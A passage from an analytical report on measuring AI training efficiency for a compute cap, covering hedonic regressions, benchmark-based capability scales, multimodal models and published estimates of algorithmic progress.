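|---|---|---|---|
| A lower estimate | 5 | 4.0 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Capability on the left | 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Compute on the left | 15.6 | 1.6 | 6.4 × 10^24 |

A regulator who uses 15.6 when the true value is 10 will approve runs 28% above the intended limit.

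Which regression is more accurate depends on why the models scatter. Random errors in the left-hand variable make the estimates less precise without biasing the slope, but random errors in a right-hand variable shrink its coefficient towards zero. This effect was large in Zhu's study, which drew 20 plausible values for each model's capability from the benchmark scores, to allow for uncertainty, and ran the price regression on each set. The estimated effect of capability on price was only 0.61 times as large as when the scores were treated as exact, and the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices dropped from about 59% a year to about 40%.

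Errors in compute have the same effect on k in the design version. Suppose outside estimates of training compute are typically off by a factor of two, or about 0.3 powers of ten, and the true compute of the models in the sample also typically differs by a factor of two. Half of the variation in the recorded figures is then error, and a true k of 10 is estimated as 5. The 3-point design appears to quadruple effective compute when it only doubles it. If the models typically differ by a factor of ten, the same errors reduce k only to about 9.2. A regression limited to the largest models, which all use similar amounts of compute, could therefore be badly wrong about k, so the sample needs to include smaller models too.

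If independent measurement errors explained all of the scatter, the true k would lie between the two estimates, 10 and 15.6, and the gain would be between 1.6 and 2, a range narrow enough for the regulator to use. But some of the scatter arises because some developers have better data or training methods that nobody outside has recorded, so the true value may lie outside that range.

### What the conversion assumes

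The formula 10^(g/k) needs a capability scale on which a point means the same thing for every model, because g and k are both distances on that scale. Ranking models correctly is not enough. Zhu tested this by removing six benchmarks that showed signs of contamination (some models may have seen the questions in training). The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But when he treated the scores as exact, the estimated fall in prices shrank from about 59% a year to about 32%. A multiplier for training compute would be exposed to the same problem.

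The formula also assumes the lines for the old and new designs are parallel. It contains no term for the amount of compute, so it gives a design the same gain in a small experiment as in the largest run. The regression could estimate a separate k for the new design, but only if developers have trained models of that design with widely different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether gains depend on scale and assumed they don't.

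A third assumption is that the coefficients are stable, so that values estimated from past models apply to the next one. Zhu found that the effect of capability on price roughly halved between the first and last of his 13-month windows. The coefficients for training compute may be more stable, because k and g don't include the mark-ups that change when competitors enter a market. But the estimates by Ho and colleagues differ considerably between generations of Llama. In their units, which use natural logarithms, k was 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues could not explain the drop. For a design worth 0.2 of these units (an invented figure), the gain would be 2.7 with the Llama 2 value and 5.3 with the Llama 3.1 value.

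The equation adds the points from different characteristics, so it multiplies their gains. Two features that each double effective compute would quadruple it when combined. This may be wrong if both features remove the same inefficiency. A regression can allow for overlap with an extra term for the combination, but estimating that term requires models with each feature alone as well as models with both.

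The data must also include every important difference between models that correlates with compute or design. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments, which can bias the estimates in either direction.

Finally, the sample must contain models that share the new model's characteristics. This is the hardest condition to meet for a new architecture, which is the case the method is meant to handle.

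### A characteristic that only one model has

Suppose the line fitted to all other models predicts a score of 100 at 10^25 FLOP, and the first model with some new feature scores 106 at that compute. As with the touchscreen computer, adding a term for the feature makes the regression fit this model exactly, so the coefficient is 6. With k = 10, the apparent gain in effective compute is 10^(6/10), or about 4x.

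The 6 points are this model's full distance from the line. Perhaps 3 come from the new feature, 2 from unusually clean training data and 1 from luck on the tests, but the coefficient includes all 6. If another developer uses the feature without the clean data or the luck, its model will score 103, and its true gain will be 2. The regulator, still using 4, would limit this developer to half the compute it should have.

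Adding models without the feature makes the line more precise but does little for the new coefficient, which still rests on one model. Suppose ordinary models typically land 3 points above or below the line. The feature could then easily be worth anything from 3 to 9 points, or a gain between 2 and 8. With nine models that have the feature and differ from one another independently, the typical error falls to 1 point and the range for the gain narrows to between 3.2 and 5. But if all nine come from the same company, the coefficient also includes the effect of whatever else that company does well.

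With only one such model, the design version gives the regulator no information beyond the model's score. That score is 6 points above the base-period line, which is a factor of 4 in compute when k is 10, with or without a term for the feature. Before the developer trains that first model, the regression has no coefficient for the feature, so the new part counts as zero unless someone supplies another estimate.

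### Where training differs from a market

The coefficients in a price regression describe what a market charges for each characteristic. Experts and active parameters are not sold on a market, so the coefficients in a regression on training runs instead describe a technical relationship between a run's inputs and outputs. This makes them easier to interpret in one respect, because a count of arithmetic operations does not depend on pricing strategy. As Zhu notes, subsidies and strategic pricing can push the prices of AI services far from their costs.

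A good average prediction is enough for a price index, but for a cap, g has to measure what the design itself contributes. A coefficient that mostly reflects the skill of the companies that chose the design would be acceptable for describing past models, but it would give the wrong limit for a less skilled company.

Developers also have reasons to influence the result. Under a cap on effective compute, a developer whose design carries a multiplier of 4 may use only a quarter as much raw compute as one with a base-period design. A computer maker, by contrast, gains little by disguising a machine's memory from a price index. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) rejects architecture as a basis for classifying models partly because developers could modify a design to escape the classification. Developers could respond to a published coefficient in the same way, by looking for designs that bring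 the same benefit without counting as the listed feature.

The design version also requires more disclosure. Erben and colleagues prefer to measure compute from hardware records, partly because this lets developers keep their training methods private. A regression on design features requires developers to disclose those methods, both for the model awaiting approval and for many earlier ones. Ho and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to exclude distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model and so benefit from compute that their own training run does not include. Developers often don't say whether they used distillation, so even this yes-or-no characteristic was uncertain.

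Training has one large advantage over a market, because a laboratory can train a base-period design today, while a statistician can only estimate what this year's computer would have sold for last year. The closest precedent in the history of price measurement is Nordhaus lighting a Roman oil lamp to measure its output.

In paired training runs, a laboratory trains both designs on the same data with the same compute, and the difference between their scores is g. Training the old design with several larger amounts of compute gives k, or gives the compute-equivalent gain directly if one of those runs matches the new design's score. The developer's skill and data are the same for both designs, so their effects cannot be mistaken for the design's. For the same reason, Whitfill suggests experiments as a remedy for the bias in data on released models.

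Cost limits the scale of paired runs. Erben and colleagues say that gathering evidence on algorithmic efficiency at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive. If a new design has a fourfold gain, matching a run of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP takes a base-period run of 10^25, which the laboratory would have to pay for solely to measure the gain. In practice it would compare the designs at a small fraction of that scale and extrapolate. Paired runs reduce the need for a large sample of released models, but the regulator still has to assume that the lines stay parallel beyond the largest pair anyone has trained, or know how they diverge.

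## Can models of every kind, including new modalities, be put on one capability scale?

Both versions of the regression need a capability score for every model in the sample, but no single test can measure them all. Base-period models would all score near zero on a test hard enough to separate this year's best models, and this year's models would get nearly full marks on a test from the base period. Researchers therefore combine many tests into one scale, using a method that examiners developed to compare pupils who had taken different exams.

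### Turning scattered scores into one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI maintains, grew out of the work of Ho and colleagues in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model one number, its ability, and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* page connects them with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

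A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope, which examiners call discrimination, sets how quickly scores rise around that point as ability increases. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. A model therefore has to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML.

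Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. This is possible because different models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. Suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 100, and both it and a newer benchmark have a slope of 0.1.

1. An old model scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its ability is 100.
2. A middle model scores 80% on the old benchmark, so its ability is about 114.
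3. The middle model scores 20% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is about 128.
4. A new model scores 50% on the new benchmark, so its ability is about 128.

The scale puts the old and new models 28 points apart even though they took different tests, because the middle model took both.

The zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Neither choice affects a compute-equivalent gain, because stretching the whole scale changes g and k in the same proportion. In Epoch AI's units, the average Llama slope is roughly 9 to 11 points per tenfold increase in compute, close to the 10 used in the invented examples so far. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has changed its fitting method since the paper.

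Zhu links the generations more deliberately. He first fits ten anchor benchmarks, then holds their difficulties and slopes fixed while he estimates everything else. Each anchor needed at least ten scores from models released on each side of 1 July 2024, and still had to distinguish the later models from one another. Fixing the anchors stops a recent benchmark with few scores from distorting the link between old and new models. But any defect in an anchor affects the whole scale. The evidence for the anchors is also weaker than for the other benchmarks, because developers themselves reported 40% of the anchor scores, against 19% of the rest.

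### A hedonic index built on such a scale

Zhu's price study comes closest to testing the method this regulator would need, because it uses estimated capability in a time-dummy regression. He collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, and fitted the capability scale to 4,605 benchmark scores for 782 models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logarithms, or about 7%. The hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%.

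The gap arises because AI companies launch better models at about the price of the ones they replace and then don't change the price. The average posted price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year over the period. Their average ability rose by 1.46 standard deviations, which was equivalent in the regression to a price fall of 0.58 a year. Subtracting the 0.07 rise leaves the measured fall of 0.51. All of that fall comes from the capability scale, so any error in the scale would carry over into it.

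The fall was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. Moving the start of the period by one month, to February 2025, lowers the annual rate to 0.43.

These figures come from the November 2026 version, in which Zhu withdrew some of his earlier results. He had first reported a fall of 0.73 a year up to August 2026. But the August prices came mostly from live web pages and all the earlier ones from archived copies, so nearly every listing changed between July and August. Among the 203 models with a price in both months, the median change was zero. Zhu concluded that the August drop reflected the change of source, and ended the period in July. He also withdrew his estimate of the fall in price per completed task, because the data were consistent with either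 a fall or a rise.

The scale did poorly in an audit that Zhu had planned in advance. He meant to check for leaked questions by comparing models released before and after each benchmark's publication, but seven of the ten anchors were older than almost every model in the data. He also tested whether models of equal ability but different release years scored differently on a benchmark. They did on six of the nine anchors he could test, including MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two widely quoted tests of academic knowledge. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but other differences between models from different years could too.

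Zhu then refitted the scale without the six suspect anchors. The table gives the annual fall in the logarithm of price, for three ways of handling the uncertainty in each model's ability.

| Treatment of uncertainty | All ten anchors | Without the six | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws of each ability | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.17 |
| Uncertain abilities moved towards the average | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) | 0.40 |
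| Abilities treated as exact | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 0.51 |

The drop is clear under the last two treatments. Under the first, which Zhu had chosen in advance, the interval for the drop runs from −0.32 to 0.67, which includes zero. He does not know which treatment is right. All six central estimates are at least 4.7 times the matched-model rate, so it is fairly certain that matched models miss most of the fall. The size of the fall is much less certain.

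### Why agreement on ranks is not enough

The ranking of the models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.998), but the regression also uses how far apart they are in ability. It estimates how much more a buyer pays for each extra unit of ability, then multiplies that by the increase in ability.

With abilities treated as exact, removing six of the ten anchors barely changed the measured rise in ability (from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations) but cut the price of one standard deviation by about half, from 1.00 to 0.48 in log price. The effects on ability and price would have cancelled out if the removal had stretched every distance equally. Over the period, the price coefficient fell from 1.24 to 0.63 with all ten anchors but rose from 0.27 to 0.49 without the six. In this market, the choice of benchmarks may therefore cause some of the instability that makes economists wary of the time-dummy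 method.

The example with three models shows how this can happen. Suppose the middle model had seen some of the old benchmark's questions in training, and would otherwise have scored 65% on it instead of 80%. Its estimated ability would then be about 106 rather than 114. The new benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall to 120, and the new model's estimated ability would fall with it, from 128 to 120. The new model's answers and the order of the three models would stay the same, but at 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the new model's effective-compute estimate would fall by a factor of almost six.

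Even with clean data, the distances between models would depend on the curve assumed to relate ability to test scores. On an S-shaped curve, going from 90% to 95% on a test takes 3.7 times as large an increase in ability as going from 50% to 55%, while on a straight line the two increases are equal. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes, with the line cut off at 0% and 100%, and both predicted held-out scores about equally well. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. This objection seems right, and it matters more to a regulator than to most users of the index.

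### From price distances to compute distances

In the price version of the training regression, the gain is 10^(m × number of points). If a change of anchors halved m, as it halved Zhu's price coefficient, every gain would shrink to its square root. A design that had seemed to quadruple effective compute would now seem only to double it, and its developer could use twice as much raw compute under the same limit.

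In the design version, the gain depends on g/k, which is reliable only if the scale is stretched equally where g and k are measured, and it probably isn't. Ho and colleagues estimate k from Llama models, the oldest of which date from early 2023, so k depends on how far apart the older tests place fairly weak models. The g of a new architecture depends on how far apart recent tests place strong ones. A defect in the tests that link the two eras changes either g or k without changing the other, and so changes g/k.

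Even small errors in estimated ability matter when converted to compute. Ho and colleagues compared ability estimates from benchmarks that leading developers report with estimates from benchmarks they don't report. Abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, a difference Ho and colleagues consider small and not statistically significant. With their average k of 0.168 (for natural logarithms), 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of e^(0.12/0.168), or about 2, in training compute.

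Capability estimates are also less precise for weaker models. Zhu's standard errors are about twice as large for the weakest fifth of models as for the strongest fifth, because laboratories and leaderboards test the leading models on far more benchmarks. A base-period line would depend largely on older, less tested models. A new architecture from a small company might also have few scores, and Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

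Paired training runs don't require measuring distances on the capability scale if the laboratory can afford to train the base-period design until it matches the new one. The laboratory then only has to judge whether the two models are equally capable, and any scale that ranks models correctly is enough for that. Distances are needed when the old design falls short and someone has to calculate how much further it would have had to go.

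### One ability or several

The scale also assumes that one number can describe a model, which works better than one might expect for language models. Ho and colleagues can account for 81% of the variation in scores this way on benchmarks with more than 40 results. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, so a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too.

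The errors follow a pattern, however. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than its overall ability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models do better. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI found a second dimension of borderline significance in the scores, which combined strength at agentic tasks (long jobs that a model carries out on its own) with weakness at vision and mathematics.

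Adding dimensions to the scale is difficult. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fits four abilities per model instead of one. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and without further assumptions, repeated runs settled on different sets of axes. The lab had to assume that human experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. The ten runs then agreed on the axes, but four still placed some older models differently. The four-ability version predicts missing scores much better than the single index, so the extra dimensions are probably real. But a regulator could hardly defend a legal limit that depended on which of two equally good solutions the software happened to reach.

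### Models that see and models that draw

The assumption of a single ability is harder to defend for new modalities, and a model's inputs and outputs are best considered separately. Models that take in images or video and answer in words fit the existing method reasonably well. Ho and colleagues include a test of physical intuition from pictures and VideoMME, a set of questions about video clips. Both have right and wrong answers, like text benchmarks. A text-only model can't take them, but the method doesn't need every model to take every test.

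The method gives no reason for assigning vision any particular weight. If a new model is better than its predecessor only at understanding images, its overall ability rises a little, by an amount that depends on how many image tests are in the collection. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions would be the same. Whoever assembles the benchmarks therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, how much understanding images counts relative to reading.

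Models that produce images, sound or video are harder to include because their outputs can't be marked against a correct answer. Testers usually show people two outputs, ask which is better, and turn the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Epoch AI leaves out such tests because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The share of votes a model wins against a fixed rival would meet that requirement, but linking those votes to the rest of the scale is harder.

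A model that both writes and draws could provide the link, just as the middle model linked two text benchmarks. Suppose two such models have text abilities of 130 and 150, and voters find their pictures and those of a specialised image generator equally good. The generator's ability is then 130 if we link it to the scale through the first model and 150 if we use the second. With 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, that is a 100-fold difference in compute. A joint fit would put the generator between the two, and its position would change whenever a company released another model that could do both.

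Two text benchmarks can be linked because models that are good at one tend to be good at the other. Writing and drawing may be correlated too, since the largest companies often lead in both. But that correlation would reflect companies' budgets rather than a shared ability, and it would not hold for a developer that specializes in one of them.

### The OECD's answer for prices

André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, a study for the OECD. They wanted to know how fast the quality-adjusted price of AI was falling across several modalities, and they didn't try to put all the models on one scale. The OECD's *AIKoD data* page gives a separate measure of quality for each type of model.

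| Type of model | Measure of quality |
|---|---|
| Text | Weighted sum of four scores, labelled undergraduate, graduate, novel and preference |
| Speech to text | 1 minus the share of words the model gets wrong |
| Text to image | Elo rating from people's votes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
| Text to sound | Elo rating from people's votes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |

All the measures lie between 0 and 1, but they have nothing else in common. If a speech model cuts its errors from 10% of words to 5%, its quality rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Dividing price by quality would count that as a price cut of about 5%, but someone who has to correct the transcripts by hand might say quality had doubled. If an Elo rating is rescaled to end at 1, the top of the range would have to move whenever a better model appeared.

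The OECD study then combines the modalities with weights that represent demand. Zhu reports that in the study's baseline demand scenario, the combined index fell by about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or about 0.88 a year in natural logarithms. He does not try to reconcile this with his own figures, because the OECD index covers more modalities and mostly earlier months.

This kind of average makes sense for prices, because a customer who spends most of an AI budget on text and a little on images cares about the average cost of that mixture. But a training cap applies to one run at a time, so an average efficiency gain has no obvious use there. Suppose training methods have become twice as efficient for text models and eight times as efficient for image models. With equal weights, the geometric average is 4, so a limit of 10^25 effective FLOP becomes 2.5 × 10^24 raw FLOP for every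 developer. An image developer could then reach 2 × 10^25 effective FLOP, twice the limit, while a text developer could reach only 5 × 10^24, half the limit.

Changing the weights would also change the legal limit, even if methods stayed the same. If analysts decided that text made up 80% of demand, the average gain would fall to about 2.6 and the raw limit would rise to 3.8 × 10^24. Demand is also a poor guide to danger, since a model with few customers can still help someone build a weapon. A government could use an OECD-style index to measure how fast AI is improving overall, but not to place a model on the effective-compute scale.

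### Do joint scaling laws supply an exchange rate?

Researchers who train one model on several kinds of data have looked for laws that predict its loss, and such a law might seem to offer the missing conversion. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, trained models on text, code, speech, images and other data, separately and in pairs. Their formula for a pair of modalities starts from the average of the losses that two separate models would reach, and adds a correction:

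L = (L₁ + L₂)/2 − S + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D again stand for parameters and data, and the other letters in the correction are constants for that pair. S is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other. The last two terms measure how much the two kinds compete for the model's capacity, and these terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Small models therefore tend to do worse when they learn two modalities together, while large enough models can do better.

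*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) fitted scaling laws to 457 models, many of them trained on images and text together from the start. Loss fell with compute in much the same way as in text-only models. The models that fed images straight into the main network did at least as well as those that first passed them through a separate image encoder. The loss result helps with one part of the regulator's task, because it suggests that the relation between compute and loss still holds when the training data includes images.

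Neither law gives an exchange rate between image ability and text ability. The average (L₁ + L₂)/2 weights the two losses equally, but that doesn't set the relative value of the abilities, because loss is an error per token and the designer decides what an image token is. Cutting the same picture into 1,024 tokens instead of 256 changes the loss per token without changing how well the model understands the picture.

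We can use the laws to compare models on text only. Suppose a model trained on text and images with 5 × 10^24 FLOP predicts text as well as a text-only model trained with 3 × 10^24. We can place it on the text scale at 3 × 10^24, with an ordinary adjustment for any other improvements in method. This ignores anything the model learned about images that doesn't help with text. That may be acceptable if the regulator is worried only about abilities that show up in text, such as planning a cyberattack, but it doesn't help with a model whose dangerous ability is producing convincing fake video.

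### A common index or one for each modality

Separate measurement has a precedent in computer vision. *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) measured progress in image classifiers alone, using their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% interval of four to 25 months. Over seven years, that rate gives a factor of about 650, compared with OpenAI's figure of 44 for matching AlexNet over the same length of time.

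Part of the gap may come from the choice of threshold. OpenAI tracked the least compute needed to reach one fixed accuracy, which was modest by later standards, while Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a scaling law to models of many accuracies. The methods also differ in other ways, and OpenAI's estimate that the compute needed halved about every 16 months lies within the later study's wide interval. Threshold effects can be large. Zhu cites a study in which AI prices fell by a factor of between nine and 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. So someone must still choose which accuracies count in a separate index, even though all its models are evaluated on the same test.

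Distances on a narrower index have a definite meaning. A point on an image-classification index measures the ability to classify images, and a regulator can compare it with the compute that earlier classifiers needed. According to its *Overview*, Epoch AI already publishes narrower indices for software engineering and mathematics alongside its general one. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may score low on a general index despite being very capable in its own field. Under a cap, that would make a dangerous specialised model look like a small training run.

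The main drawback of separate scales is that they have no common unit. An index for video generation can't start before video generators were good enough to compare, so its base period would be later than the one for text. Its effective compute would be measured relative to early video methods, so 10^25 units of it would have no relation to 10^25 units of effective compute for text. The regulator would have to set a limit for each modality by judging what level of ability is dangerous there. Leaving this to judgement is uncomfortable, but a common index involves the same judgement in the choice of benchmarks, where it is harder to see and challenge.

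On balance, a common index is defensible for models that produce text, including those that also accept images, as long as the regulator publishes results for several sets of anchors. Models that generate images, sound or video need their own scales, if the cap covers them.

Models that handle both text and images would then appear on more than one scale, and there would have to be a rule for counting their compute. For example, a run might use 3 × 10^24 raw FLOP, with estimated gains of 2× for text and 5× for images, under a limit of 10^25 effective FLOP on each scale. If the whole run counts on both scales, it comes to 6 × 10^24 for text and 1.5 × 10^25 for images, which exceeds the image limit, so the run is prohibited. If the developer may assign only a third of the compute to images, the image figure falls to 5 × 10^24 and the run is legal. Outsiders can't check such a split, because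 training on one kind of data can improve performance on the other. Counting the whole run on every scale is stricter than necessary for general-purpose models, but it gives developers no reason to relabel their compute.

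## What do regressions across released models show about training efficiency?

Researchers have already run regressions much like the design version on released language models. Most measure a model's methods only by its publication date, and a few use features of the design and the training data. Their results give some idea of how well a regulator could estimate g and k from public information.

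### The calendar in place of characteristics

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues took the equation that predicts a dense transformer's loss and let each part of the loss shrink with time:

L = (A/N^α) × exp(−r(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × exp(−s(Y − Y₀))

N is again the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Y the publication date and Y₀ the reference year. The rate r measures how fast the first part of the loss falls with N fixed, and s measures how fast the second part falls with D fixed. The equation leaves out E, the loss that no amount of training can remove, because the data gave only a poor estimate of it.

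This is effectively a time-dummy hedonic regression, with a smooth trend instead of a separate coefficient for each period. Its only characteristics are N and D, so the trend absorbs everything else that changed, including new architectures, better training procedures and cleaner data. It also absorbs the growth in context length, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. According to a rough calculation in the paper, the reduction in loss from longer contexts may equal 10% to 60% of the reduction attributed to the whole trend.

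The data cover 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, mostly from published papers. About 231 models had everything the equation needs: a loss, a date, a parameter count and an amount of data. The fitted values were α = 0.068, r = 0.004, β = 0.040 and s = 0.036, which give the rate of progress as follows:

1. Effective parameters grow at r/α, or about 0.06 a year in natural logarithms.
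2. Effective data grows at s/β, or 0.90 a year.
3. Compute is proportional to parameters times data, so effective compute grows at the sum, 0.96 a year.
4. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every 0.69/0.96 years, or a little under nine months.

The published estimate is that training efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, which is a factor of about 2.7 a year. The doubling time is a median over many resamplings of the data, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

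Step 2 seems to show that almost all the progress came from better use of data, but the split is unreliable. Neither r nor s is significantly different from zero on its own, and the data determine only their combined effect. The estimate also depends on the choice of equation. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The ten best together give an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or a 256-fold to 1.6-fold improvement each year.

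One version of the regression also included an actual design characteristic, whether the model was a transformer (103 were and 127 were not). Transformers had 4.6% lower loss at the same size, amount of data and date, which is equivalent in the regression equation to a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

A 4.6% difference in loss corresponds to a factor of 7 in compute because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. The two figures imply that doubling compute lowers the loss by only about 1.6%. If doubling it lowered the loss by 3.2%, the same 4.6% advantage would correspond to a factor of about 2.7, so the sensitivity to k also appears in real data.

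Separating the effect of an architecture from the effect of time also takes a lot of data. When Ho and colleagues estimated the trend without transformers, the central estimate hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. The remaining models, half of a dataset built from a decade of publications, were not enough to establish whether methods were improving at all.

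### Four estimates of the yearly rate

Later estimates are mostly higher, with wide ranges. The table gives the factor by which the training compute needed for a given result falls each year.

| Method | Central estimate | Range | What it holds constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on loss (2024) | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Loss on three collections of text |
| Regression on a capability scale (2025) | 6 | 2 to 50 | Position on the scale, without models known to be distilled |
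| Least compute at each benchmark score (2025) | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around a forecast of 20 | Score on an index of ten benchmarks |
| Judgement from the literature | 10 | 2 to 50 | General capability, counting all training compute |

The first row is the estimate just described, as Epoch AI lists it in its newsletter post on software progress. Its interval is wider than the original because it comes from updated data.

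The second row comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Ho and colleagues estimated k from the Llama families and then tracked how the unexplained part of each model's capability, b, rose over time. At their average k of 0.168, a sixfold yearly gain corresponds to a rise in b of about 0.30 units a year. The same rise would mean a twelvefold gain with the k of 0.12 from Llama 3.1, and a 4.5-fold gain with the 0.20 from Llama 2. The answer also depends heavily on the method, as it did with the three invented computers. An ordinary least-squares regression gave a twentyfold yearly gain, and a direct comparison of models with similar capability gave about tenfold, with individual results from 2 to 400.

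The third row is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. For each of a series of scores on a benchmark index, the post fits a line through the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model. The slope shows how fast the compute needed to reach that score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was about 60.

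This method doesn't need k, but it depends on very few models. At one score the fitted line implied a 30,000-fold improvement each year. Epoch AI illustrates how such figures arise with GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extended over twelve months, that is a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, but the gap reflects different methods at two companies in the same summer. Errors in the compute estimates add to the problem, because underestimating a model's compute can make it a record-holder, while overestimating it usually excludes the model.

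The last row is the judgement of Anson Ho, who wrote the post and led both regression studies. He puts an 80% probability on the range from 2 to 50 and says his answer might change from day to day. The four estimates share people and data, since MIRI used Epoch AI's figures for training compute. Their agreement that progress is fast is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four separate studies. A simple comparison also suggests that progress is fast. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does much better on the MMLU test. Epoch AI calculates that this corresponds to an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year.

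### Data, distillation and scale

Part of the difference between 3 and 60 comes from how the estimates measure improvement. The 2024 regression uses how well a model predicts ordinary text after pre-training. The later estimates use benchmarks, so they also include some of the gains from post-training and from data that developers chose because it resembles the tests. Adding thousands of worked mathematics problems to the training data, for example, may greatly raise a benchmark score without helping the model predict an encyclopaedia article.

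Epoch AI doubts that new algorithms alone could make training ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are not very different. Epoch AI suggests that better data, including text written by other AI models, explains much of the gap.

Distillation can produce very large apparent gains when the calculation counts only the compute used to train the smaller model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of the model it learned from with 3% of the training compute, an apparent gain of more than 30-fold. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP to train a large model and 3 × 10^23 to train a small one that learns from it and performs almost as well. The apparent gain of about 33-fold disappears when the compute for both models is counted.

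MIRI's post deliberately includes distilled models because it measures how quickly other developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. That is reasonable for a regulator worried about dangerous models spreading to smaller developers, but less suitable for judging how far a developer could go beyond today's best models with a given amount of compute. Epoch AI points out that distillation lowers the compute needed to match an existing model but doesn't give access to higher capabilities. A single yearly multiplier would therefore be wrong for at least one of these two purposes.

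Scale-dependent gains, which make measured progress depend on the base period, can also bias these regressions. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the eight-month halving time is mostly such an artefact. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, the estimated improvement in methods over those seven years is tenfold, even if the methods stayed the same.

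Byrnes thinks that changes to the learning algorithm since the transformer, including architecture, have brought less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. If the compute needed had halved every 8.4 months, the gain over eight years would be about 2,800-fold. He checks his view against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 and, seven years later, costs about 600 times less to train. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 2.5 to running the hardware more efficiently, 5 to better learning algorithms and 8 to better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, so on his figures the compute needed fell by a factor of 40, which is a factor of about 1.7 a year.

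Byrnes's split is a guess, and he says he wrote the post quickly and is not an expert on the subject. His argument about scale relies on small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Those runs stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the comparison with the largest models of 2023 extends the fitted lines by a further five powers of ten. Still, the objection applies to any regression that gives a method the same multiplier at every scale. Even the 2024 paper's transformer term has this limitation, since its gain rises only from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25. In the runs by Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch AI reports, the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP to 26 at 3 × 10^16. The regression could hardly have detected such growth, because it assumes that being a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size.

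### Replacing the calendar with families and developers

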